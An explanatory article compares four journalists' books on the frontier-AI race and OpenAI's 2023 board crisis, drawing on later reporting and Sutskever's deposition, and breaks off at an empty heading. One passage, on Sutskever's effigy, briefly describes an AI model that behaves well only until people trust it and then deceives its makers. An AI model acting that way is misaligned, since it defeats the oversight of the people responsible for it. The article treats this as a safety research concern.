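# Books on the AI industry and the lab race, 2024–2025

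## The books and how they were reported

Between September 2024 and May 2025, four journalists published books for general readers about the companies racing to build advanced AI. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* came first, followed by Gary Rivlin's *AI Valley*, and then Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, both on 20 May 2025. All four books cover frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and all four include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT set off the present boom. The journalists retell many of the same events, but they spoke to very different people, and that explains much of the difference between their books.

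### The events the books retell

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Olson recalled on the podcast Keen On America that scientists who talked about AGI at the time risked ridicule. Facebook offered $800 million for the company, but Mark Zuckerberg refused the ethics board the founders wanted, which would have had legal control over any AGI they built. Google agreed to the board and bought DeepMind for $650 million in 2014, but by Olson's account the board was never set up.

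OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Altman started it with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, on pledges of about a billion dollars. It too aimed at AGI, which it defines in terms of economically valuable work. Musk had invested in DeepMind and did not want Google alone to control AGI. He left OpenAI in 2018. Large models cost a great deal to train, so Altman set up a for-profit arm and took investment from Microsoft. Some of OpenAI's researchers worked on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Some of them left and founded a rival lab, Anthropic, in 2021.

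ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design it was built on, but Google had held back its chatbots, partly (Olson says) for fear of damaging its search business. Now Google and its competitors hurried. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, noted that by 2025 Microsoft was backing OpenAI, Amazon and Google were backing Anthropic, and Musk had his own lab, xAI. During this race, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman on a video call. About a week later he was running the company again, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him had lost their seats. Insiders call this crisis "the blip".

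### Four ways into the same story

The four authors had very different levels of access to the people they wrote about. In journalism, access means that those people give interviews or let the reporter watch them work.

| Book | Published | Main figures | Source base |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Supremacy*, Olson | 10 September 2024 | Altman and Hassabis | Interviews with both men; unnamed staff and former staff; a great deal of published material |
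| *AI Valley*, Rivlin | March 2025 | Reid Hoffman, Suleyman, founders and investors | Over a year spent following them |
| *The Optimist*, Hagey | 20 May 2025 | Altman | More than 200 interviews, including Altman, family and friends |
| *Empire of AI*, Hao | 20 May 2025 | OpenAI, and people far from it who bear the costs | 300 interviews with 260 people; emails, memos and Slack messages; no access from the company |

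Olson writes a technology column for Bloomberg and earlier reported for the Wall Street Journal and Forbes. She sent her agent the idea for the book about a month after ChatGPT appeared and was writing the closing pages in March 2024. Kirkus Reviews gives the publication date as 10 September 2024. The first half is a double biography of Altman and Hassabis. Olson argues that both men meant AGI to serve humanity and tried to invent forms of ownership that would keep any single corporation from controlling it. Both gave way because only the largest technology companies could pay for the computing power. In *The Race for AI Supremacy*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), she describes a "gravitational pull" rather than bad faith, and says she would have called the book *Governance* if anybody would buy a book with that title.

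Olson interviewed both men. In a note on sources, she explains that a present-tense verb ("says", "recalls") marks a quotation from one of her own conversations. In her chapter about Altman's youth, the headmaster of his school "recalls" things, so Olson talked to him. But Altman's remark about what AOL chat rooms meant to a gay teenager in St. Louis comes from a New Yorker profile, and his advice to learn about people by playing poker comes from a podcast. Olson says she listened to countless hours of such podcasts while running.

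At least in the opening and closing pages, the two men mostly told her directly the kind of thing chief executives tell everyone. Altman said that AI could be the most amazing tool people have ever made. When she asked Hassabis whether AGI still needed the ethics board he had once wanted, he said that DeepMind had matured and that Google was a wonderful place.

Olson got her best material from other people. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to break away from Google and become what they called a "global interest corporation", with former politicians on its board. They approached Barack Obama and Al Gore, and flew the whole staff to Scotland to announce the plan. Olson found that Google had signed a term sheet, an outline agreement, promising the new body $15 billion over ten years. Google then changed its mind, and Hassabis told the staff at a meeting, which Olson dates to April of 2020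 or 2021, that the talks were over. On Keen On America, she said she did not know who at Google had told Hassabis, but assumed it was Sundar Pichai, the chief executive.

That gap is typical of reporting that relies on former employees. Everyone at DeepMind heard the announcement, so Olson could learn what Hassabis said and how people reacted. Very few of them can have been present when Google told Hassabis. Most of her sources also asked not to be named because they feared consequences, so readers can't tell whether two "former employees" worked in separate parts of the company or worked closely together and had the same grievance.

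Rivlin covered the same industry from the investors' side. A Pulitzer Prize winner and former New York Times reporter, he has written about technology since the mid-1990s, and *AI Valley* follows nine earlier books, according to the Info-Tech Research Group. For more than a year he followed founders and venture capitalists who hoped to make money from the boom. According to New Books Network's summary of *AI Valley* (2025), he got into Inflection AI and OpenAI through Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and one of the best-connected investors in Silicon Valley. Rivlin worries most about "so much power in the hands of few people", as Michigan Public (2025) quoted him, and he wants regulation.

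Inflection is his best case for it. Hoffman co-founded the company in 2022 with Suleyman, who had by then left Google. It raised more than a billion dollars and built a chatbot, Pi, meant to be good company more than a good search tool. Its "personality engineers" hired therapists, playwrights and even comedians to help give Pi some emotional intelligence. In 2024 nearly everyone left for Microsoft, where Suleyman took charge of a new group, Microsoft AI. Rivlin notes that people had never seen a founder leave a startup in quite this way. Olson tells the story too, in a few lines, and supplies a motive: by hiring the team without buying the company, Microsoft probably hoped to avoid the attention of competition regulators. If a startup with that much money and those founders could not stay independent for two years, it is hard to see which one could. (Anthropic so far has, though with Amazon's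 and Google's money.)

A reporter who is present as events happen can record what people expected before they knew the outcome, which later interviews can't recover. Rivlin could describe Pi's makers as people who thought they might win. But a source who makes introductions also influences whom the reporter meets, and Rivlin's was Hoffman, a founder of the company whose failure he was describing. The book treats Hoffman's outlook favourably. According to a programme note on Audioboom, Rivlin separates "doomers", who fear that AI could bring catastrophe, from accelerationists, who want it built fast, and adds "bloomers", optimists who accept some caution, with Hoffman as his example. "Bloomer" is plainly the most flattering of the three names. Other writers call the accelerationists "boomers". Many doomers belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the most effective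 ways to do good and funds much of the work on AI safety. Rivlin also admits to having loved Pi. None of this makes his account wrong, but readers should keep Hoffman's role in mind.

Hagey had the most help from her subject, Sam Altman. She is a Wall Street Journal reporter who covered the media business for years, and her earlier book, *The King of Content*, was about Sumner Redstone and the fight over Viacom and CBS. *The Optimist* grew out of a profile of Altman that she and Berber Jin published in the Journal in spring 2023, according to *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* (RealClearBooks, 2025). Her British publisher counts more than 200 interviews. Another description of the book lists more than 250, with family, friends, teachers, mentors, co-founders and investors, as well as hours with Altman himself. Before publication, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had taken part in only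 two of the forthcoming books, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance.

She argues that OpenAI's rise and its crises both follow from Altman's character. She portrays him as a brilliant dealmaker who loves risk, believes in technological progress almost as others believe in God, and sometimes moves too fast for the people around him. A book of this kind depends heavily on access, because a writer can't reconstruct a man's childhood from Slack messages.

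Cooperation on this scale did not, on the whole, keep the awkward parts out. Hagey and Hao both report that colleagues at Loopt, the phone-location startup Altman ran in his twenties, twice asked the board to remove him, as The Economist points out in *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*. Hagey had access and Hao did not, so the story is probably sound, although both may have heard it from the same former colleagues. Access did not guarantee answers, however. When Hagey put it to Altman that by turning OpenAI into a business he had helped bring on the arms race the nonprofit was supposed to prevent, he mostly equivocated, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist*.

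A subtler risk is that a biographer who spends hours with a man, and more with his family, may rely on explanations of his conduct that mostly come from him. The Economist thinks that Hagey excuses some of Altman's conduct as a dislike of conflict. That explanation may be right, but the people who know him best, who would be the first to offer it, also have the strongest reasons to do so.

Hao had no such access. She studied mechanical engineering at MIT, became senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review and then reported for the Wall Street Journal. She visited OpenAI in 2019, when it still presented itself as an open and idealistic nonprofit, and published a critical profile in February 2020. The company then refused to speak to her for three years. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) recounts that while she was working on the book, OpenAI's press team invited her to interview employees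 at the San Francisco headquarters and later withdrew the invitation.

So Hao bypassed the press office. According to the host of the interview programme Downstream, she conducted 300 interviews with 260 people. This is why some published accounts give the size of her reporting as 260 and others as 300. Big Think also gives 260 as the number of people. Of the interviews, 150 were with about 90 current and former OpenAI employees. (That leaves 150 interviews for the other 170 people, so either the figures are rounded or Hao interviewed some people together.) She also had emails, company memos and messages from Slack, the chat software OpenAI's staff used at work.

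Documents like these are valuable because a message from 2023 keeps its original date and wording, while a witness two years later remembers it in light of what happened since. But somebody chose which messages to pass on, and an unrecorded phone call may have settled the matter. Hao's interviews are also skewed, because staff who will talk to a reporter their employer is avoiding are more likely than others to be unhappy with that employer. Ninety people is a large number for this kind of work, and some of them were executives, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as malcontents. Still, Hao's readers learn Altman's reasons mostly secondhand, from people who watched him act.

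Her book also covers much more of the world outside San Francisco than the others do, with reporting from half a dozen countries. Hao argues that OpenAI and its rivals resemble empires because they take data, labour, water and energy from people with little say in the matter, and justify it by promising a technology that will benefit everyone. In Colombia she profiles a refugee who labels training data for pennies, and in Kenya a contract worker who sifted violent and toxic text for a couple of dollars an hour. In Chile and Uruguay she meets activists fighting proposed data centres in places short of drinking water. These are the concerns of AI ethics, which deals with the present harms of AI, such as bias, labour conditions and concentrated power. Access to OpenAI would not have uncovered them, since few people at its headquarters ever meet the contracted workers. Portraits can show that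 such work exists and what it does to a person, but Hao needs figures from elsewhere to establish how common the worst of it is.

### Earlier and later books

An earlier book of this kind, Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), followed the researchers who brought modern AI to Google and Facebook, and Olson lists it among her sources. Tae Kim's *The Nvidia Way* (2024) and Stephen Witt's *The Thinking Machine* (2025) are about Nvidia, which sells most of the chips the labs use to train their models.

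Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis, came out in March 2026. Mallaby talked regularly with Hassabis for three years and interviewed colleagues, rivals and critics in hundreds of sessions, according to tianpan.co (2026). He learned that Hassabis had secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind, TBPN Digest (2026) reports. Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete*, published later that year, is closer to a campaigning book, subtitled *The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us—and How to Stop It*.

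## How the books portray AI safety

Several of the people in these books who most feared AI also did much to build it. Hagey and Rivlin describe that fear largely through Altman and Hoffman, who went ahead with AI anyway. Olson and Hao are more critical of the labs, but neither thinks machine takeover deserves the most attention, and Hao thinks the fear of it has done harm.

### Altman and Hoffman on the dangers

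Hagey begins *The Optimist* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known doomer. In spring 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. According to Ian Haworth's review in the Washington Free Beacon, people like Altman take the opposite view and expect AI to free humanity from its old burdens. Peter Thiel, the investor who mentored both Yudkowsky and Altman, calls the pessimists "black-pilled and Luddite".

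Altman fits his side of that contrast badly. In *On Sam Altman*, Häggström (2025) recalls that before OpenAI existed, Altman said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, though some great companies would come first. In 2023 Altman talked of "lights out for all of us" and signed a public statement on the risk of extinction.

Hagey's best evidence of how Altman uses such warnings comes from his time at Loopt, years earlier. Loopt's app showed people where their friends were, which could also help a stalker. In Hagey's account, quoted in Transformer's *Book Review* of both Hagey and Hao, Altman talked about the dangers to anyone who would listen and used them to present Loopt as the careful company in its field. He then went to Washington and suggested that lawmakers regulate the industry early, with Loopt helping them decide on the rules. Transformer finds the similarity to OpenAI's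 later lobbying striking.

Olson noticed the same habit without using the Loopt material. She told Hendrix that Altman leans towards awkward subjects to protect himself from trouble later. After ChatGPT came out, he toured the world's capitals asking for regulation, which delighted officials. At a Senate hearing, one senator asked whether he would like to be the regulator, and he said he liked his present job.

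The technique is older than OpenAI. Altman's fear may still be sincere, because people can make use of a worry they really have, and he was predicting the end of the world before he had an AI company to promote. Häggström complains that Altman went quiet about extinction after the board crisis and that Hagey never finds out why. Hagey spent hours with Altman and was well placed to ask. Altman may have seen reassuring evidence or decided that the subject was bad for business.

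Rivlin's main guide to the subject was Hoffman, who also supplied some of his categories. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Embracing AI*, Hoffman sorts people into four groups. Doomers want to stop AI, gloomers expect it to take people's jobs whatever anyone does, zoomers want to go as fast as possible, and bloomers want to move forward with some caution. Hoffman calls himself a bloomer. Rivlin's list leaves out the gloomers, so it has no category for people who think AI could do great damage while working exactly as its makers intend.

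According to Audioboom, Rivlin dismisses Musk's talk of "laser robots" subjugating humanity and prefers to discuss privacy and copyright. But laser robots are the easiest version of the fear to dismiss. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, left Google to warn that AI could end in disaster, and put the chance that it exterminates humanity at 10 per cent. In the review *Is AI a saviour or a demon?*, Poole (2025) mentions Hinton and also finds *AI Valley* close to hagiography in its treatment of Hoffman. Rivlin's preference is understandable because he spent a year around Inflection, the maker of the companion chatbot Pi. People confide in companion chatbots, so privacy is the obvious worry there. That year would teach him much less about whether people could control a far more capable system.

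### Olson on oversight and its critics

Olson treats safety mainly as a question of ownership. She told Hendrix that Hassabis and Altman both worried less about killer robots than about a single corporation controlling AGI. DeepMind's attempt to leave Google got further than outsiders knew, and some of the eminent people its founders approached had agreed to join the new board. But every safeguard the founders designed, from the ethics board to the endowment, needed Google's consent, which Google could withdraw.

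She blames the cost of computing and thinks the outcome may have been inevitable in the world as it is, which is generous to the men who signed the deals. Hao doubts that it was inevitable. By her account, other companies in Silicon Valley and China did not spend so heavily on large language models until ChatGPT had shown that people wanted them. If Hao is right, OpenAI's leaders chose the expensive method that then made them dependent on Microsoft.

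Olson also devotes a chapter, "The Fight Back", to the AI ethics researchers. Well before ChatGPT, a group at Google and the University of Washington, many of them women, warned in a paper known as *Stochastic Parrots* that very large language models could entrench stereotypes and spread misinformation. Google fired two of them, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who were among its sharpest internal critics. At about the same time, it ended the talks over DeepMind's independence, rejecting outside oversight of its most advanced lab.

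Olson argued on Keen On America that universities judge AI by its power and seldom by fairness or human well-being, because the big technology companies pay for the research. She described the research as "completely funded" by them, which is too strong, since governments pay for some of it. She had also noticed by late 2024 that the ethics researchers were getting less attention than in the months after ChatGPT's release, though she said this might only reflect her own social media feed.

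People who talked to her about AGI often sounded religious. A former effective altruist who grew up Southern Baptist called AGI "rapture for nerds", because believers were always sure it was coming and vague about what it would be like. DeepMind depended on Google's money, but a former executive remembered managers there saying in earnest that they wouldn't need to worry about raising money in a few years, because AGI would have abolished the economy.

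### Effective altruism and its money

Hao describes in detail the rise of effective altruism, the movement that Olson's former effective altruist had left. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), the tenth chapter of *Empire of AI*, she starts from expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, used it in 2013 to argue that a graduate could do more good by getting rich and giving the money away than by working for a charity. In his example, the donor pays for two workers at charities ten times as effective as the one the graduate would have joined, which does 20 times as much good. If half of what the graduate would have achieved there would have happened anyway, the donor does 40 times as much good. The numbers are arbitrary, as Hao says, though MacAskill thought them conservative.

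The same reasoning can make a small chance of human extinction more important than almost anything else, because the loss would include everyone who might have lived later. Effective altruists looked for problems that were large, solvable and neglected, and rogue AI was among those they recommended working on. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna paid for much of the work through Open Philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised up to a billion dollars more for the movement's causes. Hao reports that funding for this kind of AI safety research passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years.

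That was a lot of money for a small research field, though much less than the billion dollars Microsoft had put into OpenAI in 2019. It still bought influence, because newcomers to the field took jobs at Anthropic and on OpenAI's safety teams, and their vocabulary spread through the industry. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sent Bankman-Fried to prison for fraud. Many people in technology then stopped calling themselves effective altruists, but by Hao's account they kept the same friends and the same ideas about AI. Hao spends more time on the donors who paid these researchers' salaries than on whether the researchers were right about the danger.

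### Hao on doomers and boomers

The boomers came partly out of a joke by some technologists, who made fun of effective altruism by calling themselves effective accelerationists. The joke turned into a serious belief that advancing technology as fast as possible is a moral duty. The Economist says boomers worry more about China winning the race than about AI itself. Hao argues that boomers and doomers are much more alike than either group admits.

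1. Doomers and boomers both believe that AGI is possible and will come soon.
2. Their belief works like a religion, with a heaven for the boomers and a hell for the doomers.
3. Each group concludes that it must control AGI, so both end up building it and speeding it up.
4. While they argue about the future, people pay less attention to the harm that AI companies do now.

Hao has a good deal of evidence for the religious fervour. TechCrunch's *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI* quotes her saying that some people's voices shook when they talked to her about AGI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy at a company retreat to represent an AGI that its makers had thought was good but that turned out to be deceiving them. Fortune (2025) repeats another of her stories, in which Sutskever told his scientists in 2023 that they would definitely build a bunker before releasing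 AGI and that going into it would be optional.

Olson heard much the same from people at DeepMind, so Hao's sources were not just an odd group at one company. But neither story about Sutskever is purely mystical. He wanted the bunker because he expected governments to covet the technology, which is a political forecast. The effigy stood for a technical problem that safety researchers study, a model that behaves well only until people trust it. Burning it shows how strongly he felt, but that doesn't mean the danger isn't real.

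Hao's best-supported claim is that people who feared AI sped up its development. She reports that Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's safety work before he co-founded Anthropic, argued that OpenAI should enlarge its language models as fast as possible and then hold back their release. He thought this would give OpenAI a lead over less careful rivals and time to make the models safe. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all 10,000 chips in Microsoft's new supercomputer at once, when PhD students in top university labs considered ten a luxury. According to *Gods and Demons*, several of the methods behind OpenAI's commercial success began as safety projects. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Many doomers later felt that Altman had taken their work and used it against its original purpose.

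Fear of AGI doesn't by itself lead people to build it. The doomers who went to work at the labs had also decided that somebody would build it anyway. Yudkowsky, who shares the fear, wants the whole enterprise stopped, and Hao notes that some in the movement want to stop or sharply slow development.

Hao supports her claim that present harms lose attention with Altman's Senate testimony. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* summarises her view that Altman, by talking about distant catastrophes and China, drew the senators' attention away from OpenAI's use of water, cheap labour and other people's data. That is a fair account of Altman's tactics and fits what Hagey found at Loopt, but it is weaker as a general rule. The European Union's AI Act, as Olson told Hendrix, deals with bias and stereotyping in models, and European lawmakers agreed on it in the same years that extinction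 was in the headlines.

### Is AGI only a belief?

Transformer's main criticism is that Hao dismisses catastrophic risk as speculation without examining it, as if nobody should prepare for a danger until it arrives. Hao also argues that the idea of AGI is absurd because scientists have no agreed definition of intelligence. Transformer replies that most definitions of AGI don't depend on one. OpenAI's definition requires only that a system outperform people at most economically valuable work, which anyone can try to measure without defining intelligence.

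The objection is good, and Hao's interviews strengthen it. In The Singju Post's *Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a transcript of a broadcast interview recorded that May, she quotes OpenAI's definition and takes it to mean that the company is trying to automate people's jobs away. Since she finds the definition clear enough to use when talking about workers, it can't be too vague to discuss when somebody raises catastrophe.

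Hao says believers can't explain how we would get from the present to the future they predict. She asked one boomer how AGI would feed people who have no food now. He wasn't sure, thought it might help the middle class, and finally suggested cash payouts, though he couldn't say which institutions would make them. She says doomers assume that human intelligence is entirely a matter of computation, so enough data and computing power must eventually reproduce it. Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* (2026), evidently a rebroadcast of the same conversation, opens with her statement that AGI is not "scientifically grounded".

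Her questions about who would distribute the wealth are hard, and the boomer had no answer. But they concern what people would do with AGI, not whether anyone can build it. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Chandra and colleagues reported in *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. So people who expected very general and capable machines were never relying on belief alone, though people can still disagree about whether to call such systems AGI.

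Hao's case against OpenAI doesn't depend on AGI being impossible. As *I'd Rather Be Writing* points out, she is mostly interested in what the promise of AGI allows a company to do, and she has documents to support this. When OpenAI began in 2015, its mission meant working as a nonprofit and sharing its research. A year later Sutskever wrote to Altman, Brockman and Musk that it was "totally OK to not share the science". By 2019 the mission included a for-profit arm, in 2020 it meant selling access to a model that outsiders could not inspect, and in 2022 it meant releasing ChatGPT quickly. Each change may have had a decent reason, but a promise doesn't protect anybody if its makers can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

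### Why Anthropic's founders left

By the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues had left OpenAI, a split that the company's staff called "the divorce". The group announced Anthropic in 2021.

Hao attributes Amodei's departure from OpenAI mainly to concerns about safety and trust. Amodei took the possibility of catastrophe much more seriously than Altman did. He also thought Altman had not been fully open about the Microsoft deal and told people whatever would win their agreement. That would be an ordinary fault in most chief executives, but Amodei saw it as a danger to humanity in someone who might control AGI. Hao adds that Anthropic later used this story to its advantage, presenting itself as the principled lab.

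The Economist, which read both books, likewise blames Altman for alienating the safety researchers. Hagey's later reporting focuses instead on a long conflict between Amodei and Greg Brockman, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*. The two had disagreed over principle since 2016, but they also fought over who would run the language model projects, and Amodei tried to keep Brockman away from them. Amodei felt that he got too little credit and missed important meetings, including one with Barack Obama.

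These accounts can both be true. Someone who thinks a technology could kill millions of people has an unusually good reason to care who runs the project, and may not be able to tell that reason apart from ambition. The people who told the story also had interests in how it was told, since Anthropic's founders benefit if people think they left on principle, and those who stayed at OpenAI look better if the split was purely about egos. The founders' actions are easier to check than their motives. They had built GPT-3 as fast as they could and went on building large models at Anthropic, so the split can't have been simply between people who wanted to race and people who wanted to stop.

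### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares.

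Transformer says Hagey is too quick to give Altman the last word, and praises Hao for presenting the episode as another example of him lying. Altman's signature doesn't quite prove he lied, because chief executives sign papers they haven't read, but it makes his denial much harder to accept. By ending on that denial, Hagey leaves readers with the version her most important source prefers. This is the clearest case in the two books of access to a source softening the author's judgment.

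The agreements mattered for safety because they could silence people who resigned over it. They also affected what reporters could learn. Olson was writing her last pages in March 2024, two months before Piper's story. At that time, any former OpenAI employee who had signed an agreement and then criticised the company to her risked losing a lot of money.

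## The 2023 board crisis in the books and under oath

When OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, the only reason it gave in public was that he was "not consistently candid" with the directors, and it didn't say what about. The news surprised even reporters who covered the company. In *Artificial* (2024), The Wall Street Journal's podcast series on OpenAI, one of the paper's technology reporters remembers being in the woods with a Girl Scout troop, and another refused to believe the news. Some outsiders soon blamed effective altruism for the firing, and others thought OpenAI's scientists had made a discovery so dangerous that the board panicked.

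Better information came slowly. In March 2024, Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, revealed that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had taken concerns about Altman to the board in the weeks before the firing. In May, Helen Toner, a director who had voted against him, said in an interview that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Hagey gave the first full account.

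### Hagey's account

The Wall Street Journal printed an excerpt from *The Optimist* on 28 March 2025, almost two months before the book came out. It opens at a dinner in Los Angeles, where Peter Thiel warns Altman that Eliezer Yudkowsky has "programmed half the people in your company", as quoted by The Decoder. The rest of the excerpt points to a more ordinary cause of the board crisis than effective altruism, which the dinner scene seems to blame.

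The Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft, reviewed models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman didn't tell the directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt.

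In the summer of 2023, a director learned by chance that OpenAI's investors would not receive profits from the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies. The board took months to find out that Altman personally owned the $175 million fund. He said that the arrangement was temporary, that he had made it for tax reasons, and that he gained nothing from it.

Then Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, telephoned Toner. He rarely called her and was too cautious to say much, but he suggested that she talk to Murati. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* retells what followed. Murati complained of a toxic management style. When she raised problems with Altman, he brought a human resources manager to their private meetings for weeks, until she promised not to share her feedback with the board. She also had a screenshot in which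 Altman claimed that a company lawyer had cleared a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip the safety committee. The lawyer told her he had not.

Sutskever had his own grievances. Altman had promised both him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct OpenAI's research. In October 2023 Toner published an academic paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety, and Altman told Sutskever that another director, Tasha McCauley, thought Toner should leave the board over it. McCauley had not said this. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, thinks this alone justified firing Altman. That seems right if the account is accurate, because a chief executive who makes up one director's opinion to remove another is trying to control who oversees him.

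Sutskever and Murati sent the sympathetic directors long PDFs by self-deleting email. On 16 November Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, voted on a secret video call to fire Altman and to take Greg Brockman off the board. Some of the other directors told Sutskever they had wondered whether he was a spy sent to test their loyalty.

The plan depended on Murati, whom the directors made interim chief executive. But they wouldn't explain themselves to the staff, largely because an explanation would have exposed her as their source. At one meeting Murati and other executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain or resign, and said the whole executive team would quit otherwise. Nearly all the employees, including Murati and Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman came back.

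### What the other books add

Hao confirms nearly everything in Hagey's account and often expands on it, according to Transformer. She reports that several senior executives described Altman's conduct as abuse and manipulation, and that he seemed to keep lying while the directors were confronting him about his lies. In her view, he was trying, bit by bit, to "cloud their visibility" so that the board could never check him. That motive is harder to establish than any single false statement, because the same incidents would also fit a man who tells each person what they want to hear and then has to deal with the consequences.

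Rivlin's account is shorter and closer to what people believed at the time. According to Audioboom's summary, he writes that the board alleged Altman gave "short shrift" to safety in favour of growth, and that 700 employees then nearly brought down a $90 billion startup. Olson was finishing her book before Toner spoke publicly and a year before Hagey's excerpt appeared, so her book explains little about why the board acted.

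### Sutskever's deposition

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit he had funded. His lawyers wanted to portray Altman as dishonest, so they questioned the people who had fired him. One of them, Sutskever, testified on 1 October 2025 in a deposition (sworn questioning before a trial) that lasted into the evening.

He confirmed the core of Hagey's story. At the request of the independent directors, he had written a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He thought they should fire Altman. He hadn't sent Altman the memo because he thought that if Altman knew of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He had written a similar memo about Brockman.

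OpenAI's lawyer then went through the memo with him and asked how he knew what was in it. He said that most or all of the screenshots, and much else in the memo, came from Murati.

| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | What he did to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, who was passing on a conversation with the OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap | Didn't ask Lightcap |
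| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Didn't ask Brockman; "It didn't occur to me" |
| Altman misreported the view of Jason Kwon, OpenAI's lawyer, on GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, with screenshots | Didn't ask Kwon |
| Altman told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would run | His own experience | Knew it firsthand |

Sutskever didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety committee, or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he had believed he knew. Since then, he said, "I've learned the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this." His memo had suggested several people the board might talk to, but he didn't remember discussing this with the other directors. He called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

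This makes the memo much weaker evidence about particular incidents. Even seventy screenshots from one executive would reflect what that executive chose to share. The incidents could still have happened, though, and Sutskever said he had learned no facts that changed his view. By then he also had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

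In his deposition, Sutskever also described merger talks that help explain the suspicion of effective altruism. A day or two after the firing, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever didn't know which side had suggested it. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were more open to it, Toner most of all in his recollection. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Toner had once worked at the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy and had just praised Anthropic in print, so the talks understandably looked suspicious to OpenAI's staff. But nothing in Sutskever's testimony suggests that the directors fired Altman to bring about a merger.

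### The New Yorker's documents

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker in April 2026. They interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents related to a close colleague of Altman's, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. They also read previously undisclosed internal memos. Besides Sutskever's material, they had notes by Dario Amodei, who had concluded years earlier that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

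Long passages appear in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. The reporters found many small incidents in the two men's papers but no single decisive piece of evidence. For example, Altman had apparently offered the same job to two people and given contradictory accounts of who should appear on a live stream. Each incident might seem minor by itself, but Sutskever concluded that such conduct did not create the right conditions for building a safe AGI.

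Farrow and Marantz strengthened some parts of Hagey's story. An employee took McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, which Altman hadn't mentioned in many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told them on the record that the matter was "completely ignored". They also learned that Altman had once agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to, which had alarmed the board when it found out. All three men confirmed the agreement, though Brockman called it informal and Altman disputed that it was a condition of becoming chief executive.

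On a call after the firing, the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the reporters he didn't recall it.

### Testimony at the trial

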